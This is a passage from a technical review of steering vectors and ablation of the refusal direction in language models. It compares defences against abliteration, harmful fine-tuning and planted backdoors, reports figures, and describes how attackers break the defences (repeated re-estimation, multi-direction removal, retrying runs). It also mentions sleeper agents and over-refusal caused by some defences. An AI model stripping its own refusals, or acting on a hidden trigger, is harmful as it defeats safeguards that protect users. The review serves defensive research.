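The same repair removed 82% of the harm in one study and only 11% to 25% of the disturbance in the other. The two measures differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably how the vectors were made. The altered vectors were harmful because someone had changed them to oppose one known direction, and the repair removed that direction. Nobody had designed the trait vectors to weaken refusal, so there was no reason to expect them to weaken it mainly through that direction.

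If refusal depends on several directions, removing one of them from a steering vector can leave others that still weaken refusal. The earlier toy model refuses when x + y is more than 3, so it refuses a harmful prompt at (2, 2), where the total is 4. Suppose a downloaded vector adds (−1, −1), and the user removes only its x component, having identified only x as a refusal direction. The repaired vector, (0, −1), still lowers the total to 3, so the model complies. If the user had identified the diagonal instead, the repair would have removed the whole vector. Wang and colleagues found that real models can also have several refusal directions.

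A natural extension is to find several perpendicular refusal directions b₁ to b_k and remove them all:

v′ = v − (b₁·v)b₁ − … − (b_k·v)b_k

Losing a few directions out of thousands should do little harm to a formatting vector, but it could remove much of the intended effect of a vector meant to reduce over-refusal, because that vector works by changing refusal. Li and colleagues leave the use of several directions to future work.

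Even if a user removes every refusal direction from a steering vector at the layer where it enters, the vector might still weaken refusal. Li and colleagues point out that later layers can turn a vector perpendicular to those directions into one that affects refusal again. A user could also check the activations at later layers, but the effect there depends on the prompt, and a jailbreak may change it.

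The repair is still worth applying to downloaded vectors because it takes little compute and does little harm. But showing that a vector is safe requires testing the steered model on jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests, at the strength the developer plans to use. Aidakhmetov and colleagues likewise recommend testing shared vectors on adversarial inputs, not just on the harmless tasks they are advertised for.

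## What fine-tuning does to steering safeguards

Testing a steered model on jailbreaks shows how it behaves with its current weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a vector that passed every test may have a different effect afterwards. How much this matters depends on who does the fine-tuning and where the safeguard is applied.

| Situation | Safeguard | What must stay stable |
|---|---|---|
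| A customer fine-tunes a hosted model, and the host keeps steering it | A vector added by the host's software | The direction, the best layer for it, the strength needed, and how later layers respond |
| Someone fine-tunes or edits released weights | A defence trained into the weights | Refusal itself, whatever the attacker changes |
| Someone plants a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning, and a defender steers against it | A vector meant to switch the behaviour off | The direction's control over the behaviour, at a layer and strength that leave the model usable |

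### Steering a model that a customer has fine-tuned

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured how far refusal directions move during fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten passes over a mixture of reasoning problems and general dialogue. During training, they recomputed the refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

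The direction drifted in all three models, fastest early in training. Drift tended to grow with depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2, but it was strong in the layers nearest the output in every model. Nothing in this data was meant to weaken refusal, so a customer can move the direction without trying to.

Drift in the refusal direction weakens an old steering vector. Let r₀ be the old unit direction, r₁ the new one and c their cosine similarity. Adding αr₀ raises the component along r₁ by only αc. In the earlier example, a jailbreak lowered a harmful request's component to 1.5, the model refused above 4, and adding 3r raised the component to 4.5. If c has fallen to 0.8, the same vector raises it to only 1.5 + 2.4 = 3.9, and the model complies. The host could get back to 4.5 by increasing the strength to 3.75, but the larger vector would also push the activations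 further in directions unrelated to refusal.

The old vector can also fail without any drift. Suppose later layers produce a refusal when the activation's component along the vector reaches 4. If training raises that threshold to 5, a component of 4.5 is no longer enough. Conversely, a large drift doesn't prove that the old vector has stopped working, because several directions can control refusal and the old one may still be among them. Low cosine similarity between the old and new directions is therefore at best a warning sign. To find out whether the old vector still works, the host has to run the tuned model with it and count refusals of harmful and harmless requests. There is little direct evidence of this kind, especially for models tuned by customers who chose their training examples to defeat the vector.

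Drift probably harms selective methods more than it harms plain addition. Conditional steering uses a threshold and capping uses a floor, both of which the developer measured on the model before fine-tuning. AlphaSteer's matrix barely changes the harmless activations the developer collected, but fine-tuning may move harmless activations into directions that the matrix does change. The host would then steer harmless requests towards refusal.

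Recomputing the vector after each training run may not always produce a usable direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) tried updating the refusal direction while fine-tuning a model, but found it "very unstable". The updated direction often failed to both cause refusals when added and stop them when ablated, so the paper used a direction fixed in advance. Its training was designed to change how the model refuses, which may have made the direction less stable than it would be when fine-tuning on a customer's ordinary data.

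A host that runs the training can also try to hold the direction still. Du and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + α Σ |r·h − r·h₀|

Here h is the activation at a token of the training answer, h₀ is its value before training, and the sum runs over layers and tokens. The penalty restricts change only along r. At α of 0.1 or 0.2, it typically reduced both the drift and the loss of safety without hurting task performance. At 1 or 2, the model became safer still but learned the task less well. Du and colleagues got a better trade-off by applying a strong penalty only early in training, when drift is fastest, and adding 1,000 safety examples. They report that this version also helped when the training data contained deliberate attack examples.

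They take these results as evidence that drift causes much of the safety loss. This is plausible, but the penalty both keeps r from turning and holds each activation's component along r in place. Either effect could preserve refusal, and the added safety examples would help even without the penalty.

### Persona vectors and steering during training

Fine-tuning can also move a model along directions for character traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

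Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied such shifts in 2025 using persona vectors. A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it suppresses that trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that how far a model moved along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much of the trait it then showed. Even training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to evil. The team also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training, which a fine-tuning service could do with every upload.

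Subtracting the persona vector from the fine-tuned model suppressed the trait. *Where is the Mind?* explains why this can work with a simple case. If fine-tuning only adds a constant 2v to the residual stream, where v is a persona vector, then it does exactly what steering does, and subtracting 2v undoes it. Real fine-tuning changes many matrices, so the shift varies with the input and a fixed vector can cancel only part of it. The result is still encouraging evidence that steering along a trait direction can control a model after fine-tuning, but it concerns personality and is little evidence of how refusal holds up when a user attacks it.

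Preventative steering counters the shift earlier, by adding the vector for the *unwanted* trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose a model has a component of 1 along the sycophancy direction, but a component of 5 would best fit the sycophantic training answers. Ordinary training would change the weights to raise the component by 4. If the developer supplies those 4 units with a vector instead, training should change the weights little in that direction. When the developer removes the vector, the component returns to about 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly describes the method as relieving the model of the need to shift.

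Chen and Arditi's team recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier checks had measured only capability. They applied the method to three models, using sycophancy and hallucination vectors, and added three safety benchmarks. Refusal behaviour changed by an amount that depended on the trait, so a host can't assume that the method leaves refusal unchanged.

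The method also requires the host to know which trait to guard against. A customer who wants to weaken refusal could pick training examples that change the model along another direction, and a sycophancy vector would not protect against that.

### Defences built into released weights

A defence for released weights has to be part of the model, and several research groups have trained models to resist harmful fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether those models also resist ablation of the refusal direction, an attack that involves no training.

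The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise, and Vaccine trains the model to withstand artificial disturbances to its activations. TAR and SEAM are explained below.

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
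| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |

Ablation still succeeded on 79% to 98% of harmful prompts. The two columns can't be used to judge which attack is stronger, because the ablation figures count a prompt as broken if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. Some protection carried over to ablation, as Vaccine lowered both rates by about 20 percentage points. TAR did best against fine-tuning but worse than Vaccine against ablation.

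The number of attempts doesn't explain the high rates for SEAM. In a separate experiment with a different automatic judge, the researchers allowed only five edits, chosen beforehand on other prompts. Across three test sets, ablation still succeeded on 69% to 95% of prompts against SEAM, compared with 14% to 56% against TAR. With the full search, ablation broke TAR on 26% of prompts from the test set used in the table, far below 83%, so the estimate of TAR's robustness depends heavily on the set-up. On another test set, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what should be the same full search.

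TAR also reduced the model's general ability, so an attacker would gain less by breaking it. The protected model's MMLU accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original and 63.0% for SEAM.

### Why resistance to fine-tuning doesn't carry over

TAR and SEAM both work by making a particular kind of training go badly. TAR rehearses attacks. At each step, the developer simulates fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the original weights θ to reduce that harm:

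minimise the average of H(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a

H is low when the attacked model is more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. The average includes only the simulated attacks, so training does not optimize the model's behavior after any other change to the weights.

SEAM sets a trap. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary answers. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers with step size η moves the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the ordinary loss by approximately

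−η(g_h·g_b)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient of the harmful loss, g_h, and the gradient of the ordinary loss, g_b, point in opposite directions. If g_h = (2, 0) and g_b = (−2, 0), a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the harmful loss lowers that loss by 0.4 and raises the ordinary loss by 0.4. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to be more harmful therefore also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

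Ablation follows neither gradient, so the trap doesn't work against it. Kuo and colleagues add that the attacker usually doesn't need to teach the model anything, because a pretrained model already contains a good deal of harmful knowledge. Harmful fine-tuning often only removes the refusals that keep the model from sharing it. If a defence blocks one way of removing refusals, attackers can still get at the knowledge by using another.

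Conversely, when Kuo and colleagues trained the same Llama model specifically against ablation, ablation's success rate fell from 99.0% to 65.0%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 76.8% of the time, the same as with no defence. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, since changing prompts or activations takes a user much less effort.

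### Durability claims that small changes overturn

Even the narrower claim that a model resists fine-tuning has been hard to establish. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to stay robust under the tests its developers considered. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran these tests on the published models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

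A retest of RepNoise kept the original code and settings and changed only the order of the training examples, which the original test had held fixed. Each attack was run five times. The original result fell within the range of the new results, but in some configurations the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

The TAR model had been trained to lose knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Before any attack, it scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, which is what guessing would give. The original paper reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and the third recovered about 45%. When each attack was repeated from five random starts, all three reached more than 60% at least once, close to the score of the original Llama 3 model.

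An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best run. If an attack works one time in five, five independent tries give a 67% chance of at least one success, and ten tries give 89%. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a safeguard is durable. TAR's headline figure was the mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. A lightweight kind of fine-tuning largely broke the defence in the original paper's results, but this was not visible in the mean.

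Small changes to the training software or schedule also made attacks on TAR more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's apparent strength to instability in the first few training steps, which is a weak defense because ordinary training practice already aims to avoid it.

They also found that neither defence had removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on material it was meant to retain, which contained nothing about weapons, brought back much of the restricted knowledge. A model can't relearn facts from data that doesn't contain them, so the facts must still have been in the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide cybersecurity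 knowledge rather than remove it.

Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may make attacks harder, and they suggest narrowing the claims made about them. They point to the rating system for safes as an example, in which one grade means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A rating for open weights would similarly have to specify the kinds of fine-tuning and editing covered, how many attempts the tester made, and how much ability the model kept. Qi and colleagues' TAR results concern hazardous knowledge, whereas Kuo and colleagues trained TAR to preserve refusals, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one rating.

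### Steering away a planted behaviour

Fine-tuning can also add a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word or date. Someone who downloads an abliterated model from a stranger has little way of knowing whether the stranger planted one. If a single direction controlled backdoors in general, the user could steer against that direction without knowing the trigger or the behaviour.

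In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers reported that a simple detector using one direction in the model's activations could identify when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They warned that their method of inserting the backdoors might partly explain why the signal was so clear.

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to turn this kind of detector into a defence on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from the six general questions in Anthropic's work did no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the defence. They also found that multiple-choice tests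 can miss damage that steering does to written answers.

Detecting a behaviour and controlling it are different tasks, which may explain part of this result. Suppose a trigger raises two coordinates, x and y, by 3 each, and later layers switch to the planted behaviour whenever y is above 2. A detector that reads x would catch every trigger. Subtracting 3 from x would stop the detector from firing, but y would still be above 2, so the behaviour would continue. The test is small and doesn't rule out a better direction, but it doesn't support using a general probe direction to turn the behaviour off.

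A defender facing an unknown backdoor has few or no examples of the behaviour from which to compute a steering direction. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that activation-based methods struggle for this reason, and proposes examining the weights directly. Finding a backdoor is also hard. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared a range of methods and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

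Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed a better-informed defender, who already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the trigger. They also assumed that the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of being an arbitrary string. They trained steering vectors to produce the behaviour without the trigger, then looked for autoencoder features that resembled those vectors. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

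Comparing the tuned model with its original may be more promising. Shone and Dunlap compared the two neuron by neuron and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. An abliterated model's original is usually public, so a user could attempt the same comparison. But abliteration itself changes the weights, so the user would have to distinguish a backdoor from the edit that removed refusal.

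## Training and editing models so that refusal survives ablation

Kuo and colleagues showed that ablation can still remove refusals from a model trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. A developer who releases weights therefore needs a defence aimed specifically at ablation. The attack works because harmful and harmless prompts differ along a direction that controls refusal, and an attacker can find that direction by averaging. Researchers have tried to disrupt each part of this process.

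| What the defence changes | Methods | How it should stop ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of refusals | Extended refusal | Spreads refusal over a longer, more varied answer |
| The conditions under which the model learns to refuse | ReFAT, ART | Trains the model to refuse while the direction is missing |
| The representation of harmful requests | Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training | Keeps the model from answering even when something disturbs its activations |
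| The attacker's estimate | Refusal aliases, Decoy Direction Optimization | Makes averaging give a less useful direction |
| The gap between harmful and harmless activations | INSEP | Leaves little difference for averaging to find |

A developer has to apply any of these defences before releasing the model, because an attacker who can download an unprotected version will ablate that one instead.

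### Longer refusals

Chat models usually refuse in their first few words, and the wording hardly varies between requests. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts, each with a neutral overview of the topic followed by the refusal itself and an ethical reason for it. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

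After fine-tuning, the researchers computed new candidate directions for each model and ablated the one that removed the most refusals while keeping at least 70% of answers coherent. The table gives results on 550 harmful questions, and the coherence and MMLU accuracy of the extended-refusal models.

| Model | Refusals after ablation, original | Refusals after ablation, extended | Coherence after ablation | MMLU before and after ablation |
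|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4%, 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0%, 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6%, 54.4% |

The original models stayed fully coherent after ablation and lost at most 1.6 points on MMLU. Ablation did more damage to two of the extended-refusal models, so an attacker gets a worse model that still refuses. Extended-refusal training also kept the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts further apart after ablation. In the smallest Qwen model, ablation reduced the distance between them by 38% before the training and by 13% after it. This fits the idea that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more directions.

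The length of the refusals may not fully explain the improvement, though, because the main comparison is with the original chat models, which had no extra refusal training. The two Qwen models refused about 93% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards, so the extra training strengthened refusal even without an attack. A control model trained on the same prompts with short refusals would separate the effect of length from that of extra training. The main results also don't include over-refusal, and they cover only attacks that remove a single direction.

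### Refusing without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues' method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), simulates the attack during fine-tuning. In some training steps, it ablates the current refusal direction while the model processes a harmful prompt, and trains the model to refuse anyway. With P for the operation that removes the direction, the model minimises

−log p(refusal | harmful prompt, with Ph in place of h) − log p(answer | harmless prompt)

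The direction moves as the weights change, so the method recomputes it every few steps.

In the earlier toy model, which refuses when x + y is more than 3, a harmful prompt at (2, 2) has a total of only 2 once an attacker deletes x, so the model no longer refuses. Training with x deleted can raise y or lower the threshold until y alone is enough for refusal. An attacker who also deletes y may still succeed, because the model was not trained to refuse with both deleted.

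The training against ablation that Kuo and colleagues tested is called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It periodically reselects where in the model to ablate, and it trains the model to refuse even when the start of the answer complies with the request.

This kind of training can make a model evade requests instead of clearly refusing them. Brugere and colleagues applied ART to a small Llama model and asked it for help with a controversial blog headline, a harmless request. The model replied that it wasn't sure what "controversial" meant. On harmful prompts, they found 163 similar non-answers that a search for refusal phrases had counted as compliance. When they pressed the model again on each one, it never gave a harmful answer, and in 159 cases it repeated its non-answer word for word. This repetition suggests that the training damaged the model more than it taught it caution.

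### Changing how the model represents harm

Circuit breakers target the content of a harmful answer instead of the decision to refuse. The training pushes activations on harmful material towards random directions or directions perpendicular to the original ones, while a second loss term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. If this works, removing the refusal direction doesn't restore the harmful answer, because the model can no longer represent what it would need to write one. However, the model may produce gibberish where it would once have refused politely, as happened in the earlier Mistral example from Brugere and colleagues, where the defence was circuit breakers.

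Latent adversarial training prepares the model for disturbances in any direction. An inner loop searches for the change δ to the activations that does most to produce harmful behaviour, within a size limit ε. An outer loop then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves safely anyway:

minimise over θ the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(θ, h + δ)

Ablation is one such disturbance, so the training should cover it if the removed component is within the size limit. But a model can also lower this loss by refusing everything, unless the rest of the training prevents this.

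*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested latent adversarial training on six models, and its results show that over-refusal can easily be mistaken for safety. The middle columns of the table give ablation's attack success rate, averaged over four versions of the test. The last two columns give the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model fully answered before any attack.

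| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Harmless questions answered, undefended | Harmless questions answered, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 98.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.1% | 6.8% | 94.8% | 20.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% | 59.2% | 96.8% | 84.4% |

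Measured only by attack success, the defence was perfect on Yi and Qwen3, but the Yi model answered almost none of the harmless questions and scored 1.00 for conversation quality on a scale from 1 to 10. GLM-4 stayed the most helpful of the six models and was by far the easiest to break.

These failures may not be entirely due to the method. For every model except Llama 3, Muhamed and colleagues trained several versions and kept the one with the lowest attack success, which favours models that refuse everything. Brugere and colleagues found similar over-refusal with the small Llama model mentioned earlier, but on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, latent adversarial training lowered harm and the model still answered most harmless requests.

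### Giving refusal an alias

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that the model writes its refusal signal along a different direction. Let y be the output of a matrix that writes to the residual stream, r a refusal direction and a a random alias vector. The edited matrix produces

y′ = y − (r·y)r + (r·y)a

The edit removes the component along r and writes a matching amount along a. Later layers would then fail to detect the signal, so Truong also fits the matrices that read from the stream to respond to the new activations as they did to the old ones. The edit can replace several directions in the same way and needs no fine-tuning.

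The results are refusal scores on an open-ended scale, where higher means more refusal. On Llama 3 8B, the score after ablation rose from 5.7 without the defence to 7.8 with it, compared with 10.0 for the unattacked original. On Gemma 2 9B, it rose from −16.0 to −1.3, still well below the original model's 7.1. The Gemma edit also cut accuracy on grade-school maths from 56.2% to 33.6%. The refusal scores can't be converted into attack success rates. The harmful-answer rates in the same table seem to have been measured before the attack, because even the undefended Gemma has a rate of only 2%.

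An alias may hide refusal only from an attacker who uses the old direction. An attacker who recomputes the direction by averaging on the edited model can pick up the alias, since harmful prompts now differ from harmless ones along it. Truong did recompute the direction before attacking, but acknowledges that iterative searches might still get past the defence. Muhamed and colleagues tested two related linear disguises, which rotate the refusal direction or add other directions in proportion to it. Once the attacker recomputed the direction, ablation succeeded 68% of the time against rotation and 92% against the added directions.

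### Adding a decoy

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal direction in place and add a much larger signal beside it. Their method, Decoy Direction Optimization, rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each rewritten neuron reads the activation's component a along the refusal direction r and writes to the residual stream along a decoy direction u, perpendicular to r. The amount it writes is

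s × βa² × σ(βa)

where s and β are constants and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With both constants set to 1, a component of 4 gives a decoy of 15.7, a component of 1 gives 0.7, and a component of −4 gives 0.3. Harmful prompts, which have large positive components, therefore produce large decoys, and harmless ones produce small decoys. An attacker who subtracts one average from the other gets a direction that points mostly along the decoy.

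The paper proves a limit on how much the attacker's directions can overlap with refusal. Let C be a matrix whose columns are differences between harmful and harmless activations, and suppose the attacker removes the k strongest directions in C. Then

overlap ≤ ‖refusal part of C‖ ÷ σₖ(C)

where σₖ(C), the k-th singular value, is the strength of the weakest direction removed. The overlap is 0 when the attacker's directions are all perpendicular to refusal and 1 when they include a refusal direction. If the decoys are perpendicular to refusal, a second version of the bound is

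overlap ≤ ρ_R ÷ (σₖ(A) − ρ)

Here A holds the strengths of the decoys on each prompt, ρ is the size of everything else in the contrast, and ρ_R is the refusal part of that remainder. Stronger decoys lower the limit.

A small example shows how the bound works. Suppose the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts is

d = 2r + 10u

Its length is √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2, so the attacker's direction overlaps refusal by 2 ÷ 10.2 = 0.196, within the second bound of 2 ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.25. Without the decoy, the overlap would be 1, so ablation might now seem to remove only about a fifth of the refusal signal.

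Ablating the attacker's direction removes all of 2r from the difference in means. The difference has a component of 10.2 along that direction, and 10.2 × 0.196 = 2. Removing a vector's own direction from it leaves nothing, however much of the vector is decoy. At the layer where an attacker ablates the exact difference in means, harmful and harmless prompts then have the same average activation, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that refusal survives.

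### What keeps refusal working

The curved response of the decoy neurons partly explains why refusal survives ablation. Suppose harmless prompts have no refusal component, and two harmful prompts have components of 1 and 3. If the decoy is 2a², where a is the refusal component, their activations are r + 2u and 3r + 18u, which average to the same 2r + 10u. Ablation leaves the first prompt with a refusal component of 0.58 and the second with −0.58. These average to zero, but each prompt still differs from harmless ones, and later layers might use that difference. If the decoy were 5a, both prompts would lie exactly along the attacker's direction and ablation would reduce both to zero, which helps explain why linear decoys failed in the tests.

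Yet the second prompt in this example ends up on the wrong side of zero, so the curve can't explain why the defended model refuses nearly every harmful prompt. Training has to teach the model to refuse with whatever signal is left. Muhamed and colleagues freeze the original weights and train the decoy directions with a loss that has four parts:

1. The model should refuse harmful prompts.
2. Its outputs on harmless prompts should stay close to those of the original model.
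3. After a simulated attack, which recomputes the difference in means on the defended model and ablates it, the model's outputs should stay close to what they were before the attack.
4. The first word of the answer to a harmful prompt should be a refusing one. Without this part, the model could learn to begin with "Sure" and refuse halfway through the sentence.

The third part is similar to ReFAT, except that only the decoys change. Leaving out one part at a time on Llama 3 8B roughly shows how much each contributes.

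| Version of the defence | Attack success of ablation |
|---|---|
| No defence | 85.1% |
| Random perpendicular decoys, no training | 72.3% |
| Trained without the simulated attack | 43.2% |
| Trained without the first-word term | 41.8% |
| Trained without the harmless-prompt term | 22.4% |
| Complete | 1.8% |

Random decoys are perpendicular to the refusal direction, as the second bound requires, but most of the vulnerability remained when they were used. When the researchers tuned the random decoys' settings for each model in a separate comparison, attack success was 2% on Yi and 10% on Qwen3, but 18% to 53% on five other models. The training is therefore essential on most models. In the theoretical part of the paper, the researchers also assume that small overlap leads to low compliance, so the evidence that the defence works comes from the experiments.

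### How the decoys hold up under attack

The next table compares the defence with four others on Llama 3 8B. RepBend, like circuit breakers, reshapes the model's representations of harm. Automated weight editing tries many edits and selects the most successful one. In repeated re-estimation, the attacker computes a new direction after each ablation and removes it too, and the table gives the highest success rate in eight rounds.

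| Defence | Harmless questions answered, before attack | Standard ablation | Automated weight editing | Repeated re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| Latent adversarial training | 20.8% | 6.8% | 82.3% | not reported |
| ReFAT | 60.4% | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| RepBend | 98.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoys | 91.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

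Decoys did about as well as the best trained defences against standard ablation, and one training run took about two minutes on a single processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the others. This excludes the search for good settings. RepBend was much stronger against automated editing.

Repeated re-estimation largely defeated all four defences tested against it. Against a version of the decoy defence designed for repeated attacks, the attack success rate was 0% in the first round, 28% in the third and 65% in the fifth. It reached 75% against a second version with different tuning. The undefended model's highest rate, measured by the same judge, was 73%, so by this measure the decoys gave little protection.

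The defence made the attack more damaging to the model. Conversation quality fell from 7.67 to 6.17 as the attack reached a 65% success rate, compared with a fall from 7.89 to 7.47 in the undefended model at 73%. But the attack took only 15 to 20 minutes on one processor, so the main drawback for the attacker is a somewhat worse model.

An attacker can also remove many directions at once. Removing 32 directions from the basic version succeeded 79% of the time, almost the same as with no defence. The defender can respond by spreading the decoy over several directions, but this makes each one weaker. If the overall strength is limited to B, the k-th decoy can be no stronger than B/√k, so a limit of 10 allows one decoy of strength 10 or four of strength 5. In one experiment, increasing the number of decoy groups from one to four raised the success of ordinary ablation from 10% to 27%, but lowered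 the success of removing 16 directions from 5% to 2%. The drop from 5% to 2% is small compared with the variation between experiments, since removing 16 directions succeeded 39% of the time in the separate test of the basic version.

The decoys also weakened text-only attacks. The success rate fell from 27.7% to 1.7% for optimised strings, but only from 55.1% to 37.5% when another model kept rewriting the request. Rewriting probably works more by disguising the request's meaning than by suppressing the refusal direction.

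Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could add decoys to the models they distribute. In their tests, they assume that the attacker doesn't have the original weights, so decoys would do little to protect a model if people can already download an unprotected version elsewhere.

### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, trains the model so that harmful and harmless prompts have similar components along the refusal direction. If p is a prompt's component along the difference in means, the method reduces

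separability = (mean harmful p − mean harmless p)² ÷ (variance of harmful p + variance of harmless p)

In the earlier example, harmful prompts averaged 5.8 and harmless ones 0.8. If both variances are 1, the separability is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5. Lowering the harmful average to 1.3 reduces it to 0.125. The model can't lower the separability by shrinking all its activations, because dividing by the variances cancels the effect.

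Removing the difference completely could remove refusal too, so the training loss has three other terms:

loss = λ₁(separability ÷ its starting value) + λ₂R + λ₃C + λ₄F

R preserves the original model's refusals, and C preserves its answers to harmless prompts. F trains the model to refuse even when its answer has started to comply. To lower all four terms, the model has to encode refusal in a way that ablating the difference in means doesn't remove.

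At each step, an adversary picks from a larger batch the prompts that are easiest to separate, and the method recomputes the direction from them, so training keeps targeting the difference that is still most visible. Training updates a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones.

Before training, a random harmful prompt had a larger component along the difference in means than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time in a small Llama model. After training, the figure was 48.8%, close to chance. A different direction still separated the two kinds of prompt 99.9% of the time, so the model had kept the distinction.

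An attacker might ablate that direction instead. On the undefended model, this produced a harm score of 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.540 for ablating the difference in means, so the direction that was better for telling prompts apart gave less control over refusal. On the defended model, the two attacks scored only 0.036 and 0.032.

Much of INSEP's improvement comes from the ordinary refusal training in its loss. On Qwen2.5 7B, the composite score, which combines low harm with usefulness, was 0.471 without a defence and 0.878 with the complete method. Training without the separability term and with randomly chosen prompts still reached 0.692, about half of the improvement. The separability term mattered more against ablation itself. Harm after ordinary ablation was 0.801 with no defence, 0.430 with only the other terms and 0.052 with the full method.

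### Seven defences, five attacks, eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks edit the weights: ordinary ablation, the affine edit that Marshall and colleagues proposed, an edit that removes several directions, and an automated search. The fifth leaves the weights unchanged and begins the model's answer with compliant text. The researchers trained each defence three times on each model, and repeated three of the weight edits with different random choices.

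The table gives averages over the models. The last column uses each model's most successful attack. Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Mean harm | Composite, mean over attacks | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
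| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP outperformed the other defences by a large margin, and it lost only 7% of its score when the attacker could choose the best attack. Refusal aliases had the second-lowest harm but the lowest composite score, because the edited models often produced incoherent text. Latent adversarial training was nearly immune to the affine edit and to compliant openings, but ordinary ablation gave it a harm score of 0.436. Testing it with only one attack could therefore have overstated or understated its robustness, depending on the attack.

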